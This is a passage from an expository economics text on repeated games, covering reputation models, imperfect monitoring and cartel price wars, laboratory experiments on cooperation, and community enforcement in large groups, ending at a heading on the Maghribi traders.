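*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) applied this idea to Selten's chain store. Suppose each of the 20 rivals thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the chain is a tough type that always fights. With the payoffs given earlier, a rival stays out if the chance of a fight is above one half.

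In the last town only a tough chain would fight, so the last rival stays out only if he thinks the probability that the chain is tough is at least 1/2. In town 19 a probability of 1/4 is enough, because an ordinary chain might also fight there to scare off the last rival. An ordinary chain would fight just often enough to bring the total chance of a fight to 1/2. After seeing a fight, the last rival would raise his estimate that the chain is tough from 1/4 to 1/2, which would leave him indifferent between entering and staying out.

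The probability needed halves with each earlier town, to 1/8 in town 18 and 1/16 in town 17. In town 14 it is 1/128, less than 1 percent, so the first 14 rivals stay out. An ordinary chain gets 5 in each of those towns and an average of 2 in each of the last six, for a total of 82. It would get 40 if everyone were certain it was ordinary. With a thousand towns, rivals would still enter only in the last six.

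This also resolves the puzzle of what the eighth rival should think after seeing seven fights. If rivals are slightly unsure of the chain's type, those fights are no surprise, because an ordinary chain would also fight any entrant that early. The eighth rival still puts the chance that the chain is tough at 1 percent, but he stays out because he expects a fight. A fight is evidence that the chain is tough only in the last few towns, where an ordinary chain might give in.

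### Which odd type?

The outcome depends on which kind of irrational player people think they might face. Wolitzky points out that a small chance that the chain store *always accepts* entry would change nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin proved more generally that a theorist who chooses a suitable kind of irrationality can make a long finite game produce any outcome the folk theorem allows in an open-ended one, however small the probability of that irrationality.

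A small doubt about types narrows down the equilibria only if there is some reason to expect one odd type and not another. In the unfair arrangement described earlier, Ann cooperates in every round and Ben cheats in every third. An odd type might follow this arrangement and cheat forever once anybody departs from it. If Ann and Ben each suspect the other of being this type, both may keep to the arrangement until near the end, for much the same reason that an ordinary Ann plays tit for tat.

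Kreps and colleagues chose tit for tat because it is simple and natural and had just won Axelrod's tournament. Fudenberg and Maskin thought the approach could be useful to anyone willing to say which kinds of irrationality are plausible, since they could more easily dismiss an equilibrium that depends on a bizarre type of player.

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a better answer for a player who meets a new opponent each time. For example, suppose a cook serves a different customer every evening. Customers order the expensive dish if they think there is at least a 50 percent chance that he will cook it carefully. They know how he cooked on all earlier evenings, and at the start they think there is a 1 percent chance that he is the kind of cook who is always careful.

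Suppose the cook is careful every evening. Whenever a customer thought he probably wouldn't be, the evening's result more than doubles the estimated chance that he is always careful. Six such evenings raise it above 64 percent, and a seventh would take it past 100, which is impossible. So at most six customers will refuse the expensive dish. If the cook is patient, six lost orders hardly matter, and in *every* equilibrium he gets nearly as much as if he could bind himself to be careful. The argument still works if customers think he might also be one of many other odd types.

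But it does not carry over to Ann and Ben, because both care about the future. Wolitzky describes a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose a certain move and nothing otherwise. Even when both are patient and each might be committed to that move, some equilibria give them almost nothing. Convincing the other player can take so long that it isn't worth the wait. Wolitzky calls games in which two long-lived players both build reputations "subtle and not well-understood."

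The experiments described earlier fit the 1982 theory only roughly. Experienced players tend to cooperate at first and cheat at the end, as ordinary players who imitate tit for tat would. But the theory doesn't explain the gradual decline that Friedman and Oprea pointed out in one experiment, and a fixed q doesn't explain why cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience.

One possible explanation is that q falls when people meet fewer committed cooperators than they expected. In a related result, noted in Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003), Matthew Jackson and Ehud Kalai proved that if new players keep taking up the same finite game, reputations eventually stop affecting how they play it. In the month-long experiment, though, the resilient cooperators gave the other players good reason to keep believing that committed cooperators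 existed.

### Why a good name fades

A reputation can also wear out within a single long relationship. Cripps and colleagues studied a long-lived player whose actions others can observe only imperfectly. Their example could describe a repair shop that serves a new customer each day. The shop either works hard or shirks, and the customer orders either premium or basic service.

| Shop | Customer | Shop's payoff | Customer's payoff |
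|---|---|---|---|
| works hard | orders premium | 2 | 3 |
| works hard | orders basic | 0 | 2 |
| shirks | orders premium | 3 | 0 |
| shirks | orders basic | 1 | 1 |

The shop always gains 1 by shirking, so in a single encounter it shirks and the customer orders the basic service. Both would be better off if the shop worked hard and the customer ordered the premium service. Customers think the shop may be a committed type that always works hard.

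If customers could see how hard the shop worked, it could keep its reputation forever, because a single lapse would prove that it was ordinary and everyone would order the basic service from then on. But suppose customers see only whether the repair turned out well. This happens 90 percent of the time when the shop works hard and 50 percent when it shirks, so a bad result doesn't prove that the shop shirked.

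A bad result also matters less as the shop's reputation improves. Suppose customers believe that an ordinary shop would have shirked today. One bad result then lowers their estimate of the chance that the shop is committed from 50 percent to 17 percent, but from 99 percent only to 95. A well-regarded shop can therefore shirk now and then with little harm to its reputation. But because it keeps finding this worthwhile, its results over the years fall short of what a committed shop would achieve. Cripps and colleagues proved that customers will eventually work out that the shop is ordinary. A reputation can last only if it is for behaviour that would be an equilibrium even if everyone knew the player's type.

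An ordinary shop can't escape this by working hard every day. If customers expected it to, they would attribute a bad result to bad luck, whatever the shop's type, and would not change their opinion of the shop. If their orders depend only on that opinion, the shop would then lose nothing by shirking.

In 1992, Fudenberg and Levine extended their 1989 result to noisy observation, showing that a patient shop still does well on average, counting from its first day. This can be true even if the shop's reputation eventually wears out, because the average depends mostly on the early years. Customers who arrive late may still get poor service.

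Something similar happens to employees. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Bengt Holmström in which employers judge a worker's ability from yearly output, so the worker makes an effort to look able. If one year's output is as informative as employers' initial beliefs, the first year's output makes up half of their estimate at the end of that year, while the tenth year's output makes up only one eleventh at the end of the tenth. The worker therefore has less and less to gain from extra effort, and in the long run stops making it.

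The remedy in both cases is new uncertainty. If a shop may change hands without its customers knowing, they can never be certain who is running it, so recent results still matter. Wolitzky describes a model of this kind by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, in which competent firms can keep working hard as long as the effort isn't too burdensome. But the remedy fails if the owner changes every time, because customers could then learn nothing about the current owner from past results.

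### Spending a good name

An owner may also use up a reputation on purpose. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that online sellers, who don't need repeat business because they can find plenty of new buyers, could build a reputation quickly "with the intent of cashing it out."

In some models, sellers repeatedly build a reputation and then exploit it. Wolitzky describes one by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which customers see only a seller's most recent dealings and trust the seller a little more after each honest one. Once customers can no longer see the last lapse, the seller takes full advantage of them and starts over. New owners can also buy a reputation instead of earning it. Mailath and Samuelson found that competent newcomers tend to buy middling brand names and build them up, while some inept ones buy excellent names and run them down.

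Longer records don't necessarily prevent this. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2023), each buyer sees how many times the seller shirked in the last K sales, but not when. Suppose buyers will accept a 20 percent chance of poor work, and an ordinary seller shirks once in every K sales. If K is 3, a buyer who sees one lapse puts the chance of another at about a third and refuses to buy, but if K is 10, she puts it at about a tenth and buys. With longer records, more buyers see each lapse, but each has less reason to punish it.

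The best evidence that sellers treat their reputations in this way comes from eBay. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the feedback that buyers left for individual sellers. A seller's weekly sales typically grew by 5 percent before the first negative comment and shrank by 8 percent after it. Further negative comments came 25 percent faster than the first one, though they did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the site, and sellers received more negative comments just before leaving than their lifetime average.

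A seller who plans to leave has no more use for a good reputation, much like a mayor in a last term, so the final run of complaints could come from sellers exploiting theirs before they go. Or the complaints, deserved or not, could drive sellers out. Sellers with bad reputations are more likely to leave, which fits both explanations. An earlier version of the study used a model in which the first complaint lowers the seller's effort, which would explain why the next ones come sooner. In that version, Cabral and Hortacsu also note that sellers who leave may return under a new name, and that some sellers build up a good record cheaply by buying things before they start to sell.

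A player with a bad reputation may have even less reason to behave well. Levine (2021) analyses a *reputation trap*, in which such a player stays dishonest and so keeps the bad reputation. Whether a firm gets stuck depends partly on what customers can find out. In a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, which Wolitzky also describes, a firm's quality depends on how much it has invested. If customers learn only from disasters, firms with good reputations keep investing to avoid one. Firms with bad reputations may stop investing, and after a disaster they never start again. If customers learn only from breakthroughs, firms with good reputations stop investing until their reputation has declined, then start again to rebuild it.

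### When honest work looks bad

In all these cases a good reputation at least encourages good behaviour for a while. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) built a model in which wanting a good reputation makes everybody worse off from the start. A car mechanic serves a different motorist each time. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants exactly what the motorist wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists see which repairs the mechanic has made before, but not whether those cars needed them.

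Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and to a good mechanic, the wrong one −2, and no repair 0. Motorists at first think there is a 1 percent chance that the mechanic is bad. If they couldn't see any past repairs, they would all hire him, and a good mechanic would always make the right repair.

But a good mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one every time, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. After eight in a row, motorists think there is a 72 percent chance that he is bad. That is too high for them to hire him, because even if a good mechanic is honest, they should hire only when the chance is below two thirds.

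Suppose he has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car needs one too. If he replaces it, he gets 1 and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up, he gets −2 but proves he isn't the bad type. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he then gets 1 from every later car, so he prefers the tune-up when δ is above 3/4.

The eighth motorist can foresee that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up and a bad one a new engine, whatever her car needs. Her expected payoff is −0.5 either way, so she stays away. Seven engines in a row therefore end a mechanic's business, so a good mechanic has the same problem with the seventh car. Repeating the argument leads back to the first motorist, who doesn't hire him either, although she is 99 percent sure that he is good.

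The argument is simplest if motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, he can get some work in equilibrium, but Ely and Välimäki proved that his payoff still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient.

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) worked out what makes this possible. Customers can stay away, and when they do, nobody finds out how the mechanic would have treated them, so he can't win them back by behaving well. The cook could, because later customers saw how the cook worked even on evenings when nobody ordered the expensive dish. Anything a good mechanic could do to attract customers must also carry some risk of making him look bad. Ely and colleagues suggest that the same problem can arise with doctors, stockbrokers and governments considering whether to turn to the International Monetary Fund.

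It would help if motorists thought the mechanic might be a third type, who is always honest regardless of his reputation. But when both unusual types are rare, this helps only if the honest type is far more likely than the bad one. Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided if the customers also care about the future. The owner of a taxi fleet, for instance, might hire the mechanic even after a suspicious run of engine replacements, because learning that he is good would be useful for years.

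## Hidden or mistaken cheating, and why more frequent dealings can hurt

In most of the games so far, Ben knows right after each round whether Ann has cheated, but in practice he often can't tell. Suppose they run a business together, share the profits equally, and work out of each other's sight. After a bad month, one of them may have been slacking or trade may just have been slow, and the accounts don't show which. Game theorists call this *imperfect monitoring*. The repair shop's customers had the same difficulty, but they were also unsure what type of shop they were dealing with. Ann and Ben each know that the other is an ordinary player with the usual payoffs, but being unable to tell slacking from slow trade still costs them money.

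### What a noisy sign costs

Let α be the probability of a bad month when both cooperate, and β the higher probability when one of them cheats. If bad months had no consequences, both would cheat. So there must be some chance that they stop cooperating after a bad month, and both must suffer because they can't tell who is at fault.

If this arrangement works, neither of them ever cheats, and both know it. When a bad month comes, Ann is sure that Ben did his share, but she has to go through with the punishment anyway, because if they let bad months pass, each of them would gain by slacking.

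We can calculate the loss using the rescaled payoffs (1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual cheating). Let v be the players' average payoff per round, and L the amount by which a bad month lowers the average they can expect afterwards. Today's payoff has weight 1 − δ in the average, and all later payoffs together have weight δ.

- Cheating today gains g and raises the chance of a bad month by β − α. The mildest punishment that deters it satisfies (1 − δ)g = δ(β − α)L.
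- Partners who both cooperate get 1 today and lose L with probability α, so v = (1 − δ) + δ(v − αL).

Putting the first equation into the second and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = 1 − αg/(β − α) = 1 − g/(β/α − 1).

This is the best average payoff that joint punishment can secure. In *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Fudenberg and Levine (2005) derive the same formula for a long-lived player who faces a new partner each round.

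If g = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a bad month is five times as likely after someone cheats, so v = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, or 2.5 in the original payoffs instead of 3. If a bad month is only twice as likely, v = 1 − 1/1 = 0. The punishments that honest partners suffer then use up everything they gain by cooperating, so they may as well cheat from the start.

Only the ratio β/α affects this payoff. A sign that appears after 5 percent of cheats and 1 percent of honest months is as good as the one above, even though it fails to appear after 19 cheats in 20. A sign that appears after 80 percent of cheats and 40 percent of honest months is worthless.

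Ann and Ben must also have enough to lose. The harshest punishment is to cheat forever, which costs them v, so L can't exceed v. With g = 1, this means that

β − 2α ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

For α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, δ must be at least 0.77. The rarer sign in the last paragraph requires about 0.97.

Patience beyond that point doesn't raise the average payoff. At δ = 0.9, Ann and Ben need to end cooperation after a bad month only 37 percent of the time, so it lasts 27 rounds on average. At δ = 0.99, they need to end it about 3 percent of the time, and it lasts almost 300 rounds. But they also give more weight to the distant future, when cooperation will probably have ended, so the average payoff is still 0.75.

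They can do better if each player's actions leave separate signs. If a sign points to Ben, he can do a round of penance. Together they then get 5 instead of 6, while mutual cheating would give them only 2. Fudenberg, Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that the folk theorem holds despite the noise when signs distinguish the players well enough. Patience helps less when many people are involved, and Wolitzky (2022) shows in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that it must be judged against the size of the group.

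### Price wars without a cheat

A cartel that watches only the market price is in the same position as Ann and Ben. Its members cannot see how much the others sell, and the price also depends on demand, which nobody can predict. When the price drops, a member may have sold more than agreed, or demand may have fallen.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how such a cartel could police itself. The firms choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all raise output for a while, then return to the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand sets off every price war. In this model the price wars hold the cartel together, since a member who expected the others to overlook a low price would start to overproduce. An outsider might still mistake a price war for the cartel's failure.

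Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti later found the most profitable scheme in which all firms act alike. In this scheme, the firms flood the market during a price war, because very low prices make the war more likely to end.

The model was inspired by the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel that controlled much of America's rail freight in the late nineteenth century. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that the committee, like many other cartels, also collected figures on each member's market share, so its members didn't rely on prices alone.

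They also describe the makers of lysine, an amino acid, who first agreed on a target price that didn't hold. At a dinner in Chicago, the European firms blamed the American company ADM, which was in fact overproducing. An ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers." The firms then had a trade association collect each firm's sales every month, and a firm that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The overseller's loss became the others' gain, so the cartel no longer had to punish every firm with a price war.

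These cases suggest that cartels try to find out who cheated when they can, but they are weak evidence about cartels in general, because historians know most about the ones that were exposed. The lysine makers' meetings, for example, are on record because the FBI filmed them. Cartels can also end for reasons other than cheating. Robert Porter, who studied the railroad committee, later wrote that reducing the temptation to cheat "is only one facet" of a cartel's problems.

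### When shorter rounds help and when they hurt

If players see each other's moves, meeting more often has the same effect as being more patient. Suppose a payoff next week is worth 40 percent of the same payoff now. Partners who meet once a week have a δ of 0.4, too low for grim trigger, which needs 0.5. If they meet every day, δ is about 0.88 and cooperation is an equilibrium, because a cheat gains only a day's advantage before the other side responds. Axelrod recommended frequent meetings for this reason, and in Friedman and Oprea's experiment people cooperated more as the rounds got shorter.

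Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that with noise, a lower interest rate and shorter rounds are no longer equivalent. A lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but when the rate is already low, shortening the rounds makes cooperation harder.

How much harder cooperation becomes depends on the kind of news the partners receive. Suppose Ann and Ben's business gets complaints at a rate of 0.1 a day if both cooperate and 0.5 a day if one cheats. A complaint in any single hour is unlikely either way, but about five times as likely if one cheats. This ratio, β/α, stays near 5 however short the rounds are, and the partners can still average a payoff of about 0.75.

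Now suppose that they learn from large orders instead, which arrive at a rate of 0.5 a day if both cooperate and 0.1 a day if one cheats. The only bad sign is that no order has come. If they can change their behaviour once per round and are patient enough, the formula gives:

| Length of a round | No order, both cooperate (α) | No order, one cheats (β) | β/α | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
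| 5 days | 0.08 | 0.61 | 7.4 | 0.84 |
| 2 days | 0.37 | 0.82 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 day | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 0.98 | 0.996 | 1.02 | 0 |

An hour without an order is normal even for the most diligent partners. If they punished each other for it, they would hardly ever cooperate.

Judging the results only every fifth day doesn't work if they decide every hour, because they see the orders as they come in. If an order arrives on the first day, they have already passed the test, and both can slack for the other four.

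### A price that never stops moving

Complaints and orders are sudden events, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied news that arrives continuously and fluctuates randomly, like a market price. They proved that as two firms can adjust output more and more quickly, their profits from collusion shrink to zero. This can happen even when a chart of the prices would make it obvious whether the firms were colluding.

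This happens because noise averages out slowly. If the firms cut the time between decisions to a quarter, the average price in each round varies twice as much from chance, while cheating still shifts it by the same amount. Cheating gains a firm less in a shorter round, but the evidence gets worse even faster, so the firms have to start too many price wars by mistake.

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, turned this into a laboratory game. Two firms each produce 3 or 4 units. The price is 12 minus their total output, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.3. It averages 6 if both firms hold back by producing 3 and 5 if one cheats by producing 4, but in 44 percent of periods it differs from its average by at least 1. Expected profits equal the running example's payoffs minus 1, so again g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The firms see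 the price in every period and can change their output every one, two or three periods.

To see whether they can collude, take the trigger price that makes β − 2α as large as possible and compare the result with (1 − δ)/δ. The top row, which was not part of the experiment, shows firms that decide four times per period:

| Periods between decisions | δ | α | β | β − 2α | (1 − δ)/δ | Can they collude? |
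|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.025 | no |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.104 | 0.105 | no |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.225 | 0.221 | yes |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.323 | 0.350 | no |

Collusion is possible only if firms decide every second period. Firms that decide every period have too little evidence of cheating, and firms that decide every third period can cheat for too long before anyone responds.

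Students at Tilburg University played seven such games each, with a new partner each time. Without communication they seldom cooperated, and the time between decisions made no significant difference. Bigoni and colleagues then let other students chat for two minutes before each game:

| Periods between decisions | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Periods before the first cheat, with chat |
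|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 3.1 |

When firms could chat, they cooperated most at the intermediate frequency, as the theory predicts. By chance, the games at that frequency also lasted longer. After adjusting for this, Bigoni and colleagues still found significantly more cooperation there than at the other two frequencies. However, the difference between these firms and those that decided every period in the number of periods before the first cheat was no longer significant.

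Chatting had a far larger effect than frequency. The tiny margins in the experiment weaken this result as evidence against the theory. Firms that decided every period missed the condition for collusion by about 0.001, a gap that students could not be expected to notice. Bigoni and colleagues also suggest that the incentives may have differed too little.

### Why side payments don't rescue the cartel

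Firms could try to pay each other instead of fighting price wars. Suppose Ben must pay Ann whenever the price is low. He then has a reason to limit his output, but Ann has a reason to overproduce, since she would profit from a low price. If both must pay an outsider, they are punished together, as in a price war. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that no such payments can sustain collusion if the price depends only on total output and the firms react quickly.

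Transfers from one player to another can work when the news distinguishes between the players. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) shows that when players act often, the kind of news determines which incentives are available. News that arrives as sudden events can support both transfers and joint punishment, but news that arrives continuously can support only transfers.

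More frequent dealings need not hurt cooperation if cheating makes results more erratic, as it might when a fund manager secretly takes bigger risks. Suppose cheating doubles the standard deviation. The probability of a result more than three honest standard deviations from the average is then 0.3 percent under honesty and 13 percent under cheating, or about 50 times as high. Shortening the rounds doesn't lower this ratio, because it changes the scale of honest and dishonest results by the same factor. Fudenberg and Levine showed that patient players can then come as close as they like to full cooperation. They consider it a special case when cheating shifts the average but leaves the variance exactly the same.

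### Releasing the news in batches

If partners do harm by reacting to every piece of news, delaying the news may help. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce suggested this remedy, and Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) tested it in *Cooperative Institutions*.

In their game, mutual cooperation paid 15 points per round, mutual cheating 2, cheating a cooperator 20 and being cheated 0. The players saw only a signal, not each other's moves, and the signal was bad with probability 1/4 if both cooperated and 1/2 otherwise. g is 5/13 and the ratio β/α is 2, so the best average payoff is 8/13 of the way from 2 to 15, which is 10 points.

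Now suppose the players see the signals only after each batch of T rounds, and punish only if all T were bad. Cheating once doubles the probability that all T are bad. To deter it, the added risk of punishment must lower the cheater's expected score by 5 points, as much as cheating gains. Honest players already run an equal risk, so they also lose 5 points on average, but now once per batch instead of every round. Very patient players therefore average about 15 − 5/T points per round, which is 14 for batches of five. The same punishment also deters cheating more than once in a batch, because each further cheat doubles the risk again.

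This plan is impractical with long batches because twenty bad signals in a row are so rare that the threat would deter only people who expected the game to last over a thousand years. Rahman's more practical rule is to punish when more than half the signals in a batch are bad. With batches of 100, honest players expect about 25 bad signals, so the rule seldom punishes them by mistake, and in theory they can average more than 14.5 points.

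The experiment, with 248 students at the University of Minnesota, found the opposite. Rounds lasted 0.15 seconds. Some pairs saw each signal immediately, and others saw the signals only every 100 rounds. Students who saw the signals immediately and couldn't communicate cooperated 56 percent of the time. Delaying the signals lowered cooperation by 10 percentage points. In a limited form of communication, players could announce how often they would cooperate and how they would respond to the signals. This raised cooperation by 11 percentage points. Students who could communicate and saw the signals immediately earned an average of more than 10 points, the most the theory allows for players who respond only to public signals.

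Most of the harm from delay was already visible in the students' opening moves. Students who knew they would get no feedback for 100 rounds were less willing to start cooperating, so the harm didn't come mainly from bad reactions to the batches later. Evdokimov and Rahman also mention an argument by the economist Jonathan Levin that frequent feedback has benefits that may outweigh the gain from better evidence. They note that the railroad cartel published its figures every week so that members could check on each other.

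### Slips and retaliation

Sometimes a player can see the other's move but not whether it was deliberate. As noted earlier, occasional slips bring the average of two tit-for-tat players down from 3 to 2.25. To see why, let e be the small chance that a move comes out wrong. One slip sets Ann and Ben retaliating in turn:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | cooperates | cooperates | cheats | cooperates | cheats |
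| Ben | cooperates | cheats by mistake | cooperates | cheats | cooperates |

Alternating retaliation continues until the next slip. If the player who was about to cheat cooperates by mistake, both players then cooperate. If the other player cheats by mistake, both then cheat. The two slips are equally likely, and another slip in either state leads back to alternating retaliation.

So in any round the chance of leaving peace is about 2e, the chance of going from retaliation to peace is about e, and the same two chances apply to mutual cheating. For these flows to balance, the players must spend twice as long retaliating in turn as at peace, and as long cheating each other as at peace. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Peace pays 3, retaliation 2.5 on average and mutual cheating 1, which makes

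3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25.

The chance of a slip has dropped out of the calculation, because making slips rarer lengthens the feuds as much as the peace.

Occasional forgiveness shortens feuds. Suppose each player overlooks a quarter of the other's cheats, at random. A feud then lasts four rounds on average, and each player loses about 2 points in all. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, a feud starts about once in 50 rounds, and the average payoff is about 2.96. At δ = 0.9, the players can't forgive much more often than this without making deliberate cheating worthwhile. A player who cheats deliberately gains 2 points now but has a 3/4 chance of losing 3 in the next round, so the expected discounted loss is 0.9 × 3/4 × 3, or just over 2.

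Ann could also wait for two cheats in a row before retaliating. A single slip then does almost no damage. But if Ben works out her rule, he can cheat in every other round and average 4.

People seem to make such allowances. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied repeated games in which a player's action sometimes differed from the one they had chosen. According to Bigoni and colleagues' summary, the successful strategies were "lenient", meaning they didn't punish the first cheat, and "forgiving", meaning they went back to cooperation after a short punishment.

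In Bigoni and colleagues' experiment, where players saw only prices, those who couldn't chat were much less forgiving. They tended to stop cooperating after a low price and not to resume after a high one. Those who could chat returned to cooperation more often. Some had agreed beforehand to do so, and one student wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". Players discussed being patient with bad results in 18.5 percent of chats when they decided every period, which was when hasty reactions were the main danger, and in 4.8 percent when they decided every third period.

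But a single conversation at the start may not be enough to keep cooperation stable. In a laboratory study, Fehrler compared games in which players saw each other's moves exactly with games in which they saw only noisy signals of those moves. Communication raised payoffs in both. With noise, however, cooperation was stable only if the players could talk before every round, and talking made them slower to punish and quicker to forgive.

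## Cooperation among many partners who seldom meet again

Suppose Ann and Ben belong to a group of 100 people who pair off at random in every round, and Ann cheats Ben. If he is the only one who holds it against her, she has little to fear, because she meets him only once in 99 rounds on average. Cheating him gains her 2 points now and costs her 2 points each time they meet again. In a group of N people, the chance of meeting him in any later round is 1/(N − 1), so his retaliation deters her only if

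δ/(1 − δ) ≥ N − 1, or δ ≥ (N − 1)/N.

For a fixed pair this is the usual 1/2, but for a group of 100 it is 0.99.

If everyone else also stopped cooperating with Ann, she would lose 2 points in every later round, and a δ of 1/2 would be enough however large the group was. Punishment by people other than the victim is called *community enforcement*. It works only if those people learn that they have someone to punish.

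### When every victim starts cheating

Players may not need to know who cheated them. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only their own experience, don't recognize each other and can't talk. Each player plays grim trigger against the whole group, cooperating until somebody cheats them and then cheating everyone forever.

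This is a *contagion strategy*. If Ann cheats Ben, both cheat their partners in the next round, and the number of cheaters roughly doubles each round until they start being paired with each other. In a group of 1,000, about 640 people are cheating after ten rounds and nearly everyone after twelve. By then Ann gets only 1 point a round.

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, derived the exact patience that deters the first cheat. With the payoffs used here, their formula gives the third column below (the figures for 100 and 1,000 people are approximate):

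| People in the group | Least δ if only the victim retaliates | Least δ with contagion | Least δ if everyone learns who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.5 |

Contagion requires only a little more patience as the group grows, because doubling the group delays the collapse by only about one round.

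But Ben may not want to pass the cheating on. If he thinks that only he and Ann have started, he might prefer to keep cooperating for a while, to slow a collapse that will eventually reach him too. Kandori solved this by assuming that a player who is cheated loses a lot, so Ben won't risk cooperating once he knows someone is cheating. Camera and Gioffré show that a loss ℓ of N − 2 is enough at any δ. For 100 people that is 98, compared with 0.5 in the running example.

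Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. In each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it reaches a cutoff, they all go back to cooperating. The cutoff is set so that a player in a fully cooperative group does equally well by cooperating or cheating. Ben, who has already been cheated, then prefers to cheat, because cheating once more does less damage when others are already cheating. In a group of four with a δ of 0.9, the number has to reach the cutoff in about 24 percent of rounds. Ending the punishment this way also lets the group recover from an occasional slip. Ellison also found a way to do without the random number.

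### A few people who always cheat

Ellison doubted that contagion would work in a large population, because a single "crazy" player who always cheated would set it off. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no rule, however forgiving, can cope with such players in a large anonymous group.

Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 1 percent chance of being a habitual cheat, independently of the others. There will be about 100 such cheats, give or take ten. Ann is an ordinary player and considers cheating in every round.

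1. To everyone else, the group then looks exactly as if it had one more habitual cheat. Since 100 and 101 are almost equally likely anyway, this shifts the probability of any pattern of behaviour by at most 4 percentage points.
2. Payoffs range from 0 to 5, so the shift can cost Ann at most 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points a round on average.
3. Whenever she would otherwise have cooperated, cheating gains her at least 1 point.

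A player who cooperated in more than a fifth of all rounds would do better by always cheating. With a million people, the limit is about 2 percent of rounds. Patience doesn't help, because the discount factor doesn't appear in the calculation. If 100 habitual cheats haven't already ended cooperation in a group, its members will hardly notice one more.

The argument does not apply when the group probably contains only one or two habitual cheats. With 100 people and the same 1 percent chance that each is a habitual cheat, it does not rule out any level of cooperation. An earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), suggests that communities could protect themselves by splitting into smaller groups. A group of 20 has an 82 percent chance of containing no habitual cheats. But people in small groups have to give up some profitable dealings with outsiders.

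### Recognizing a partner, and hearing about one

Anonymity is an extreme assumption, since most people recognize those they have dealt with before. If each pair meets often enough, recognition solves the problem because Ann can play grim trigger separately with each partner. A habitual cheat then spoils only his own relationships.

When pairs seldom meet, recognizing partners is not enough to sustain cooperation. In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky again assumed a small chance of habitual cheats, and found that cooperation disappears if the group is very large compared with the number of rounds players care about. In each round, Ann learns only whether her current partner cooperated. She can pass on what she knows about other people only by cooperating or cheating herself, which also conveys just one of two messages. In a group of 1,000, it therefore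 takes on the order of 1,000 rounds to keep track of everybody. At a δ of 0.99, a punishment that far off does almost nothing to deter cheating today.

Conversation removes the bottleneck. If each player keeps a blacklist of people who have cheated an ordinary player, and partners compare lists before they choose their moves, a single meeting can pass on news about hundreds of people. Word of Ann's cheating then reaches nearly everyone within a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. The news that *somebody* has cheated spreads about as fast under contagion, but with gossip, players also learn who cheated, so they can punish Ann and go on cooperating with everyone else.

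Blacklists aren't quite an equilibrium, because they break down in the unlikely event that most of the group are habitual cheats. Sugaya and Wolitzky constructed a more complicated version in which players cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are ordinary. They also proved that cooperation still fails if partners can exchange only a few different messages, such as a general warning that the group contains cheats.

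People must also have a reason to tell the truth. Wolitzky describes models in which the community can't rely on victims' reports if it shuns cheats forever. A victim who has lost a partner for good has less to lose, so he may prefer to keep quiet and cheat the next person himself. If the community eventually takes cheats back, victims can have a reason to report them honestly.

### The Maghribi traders

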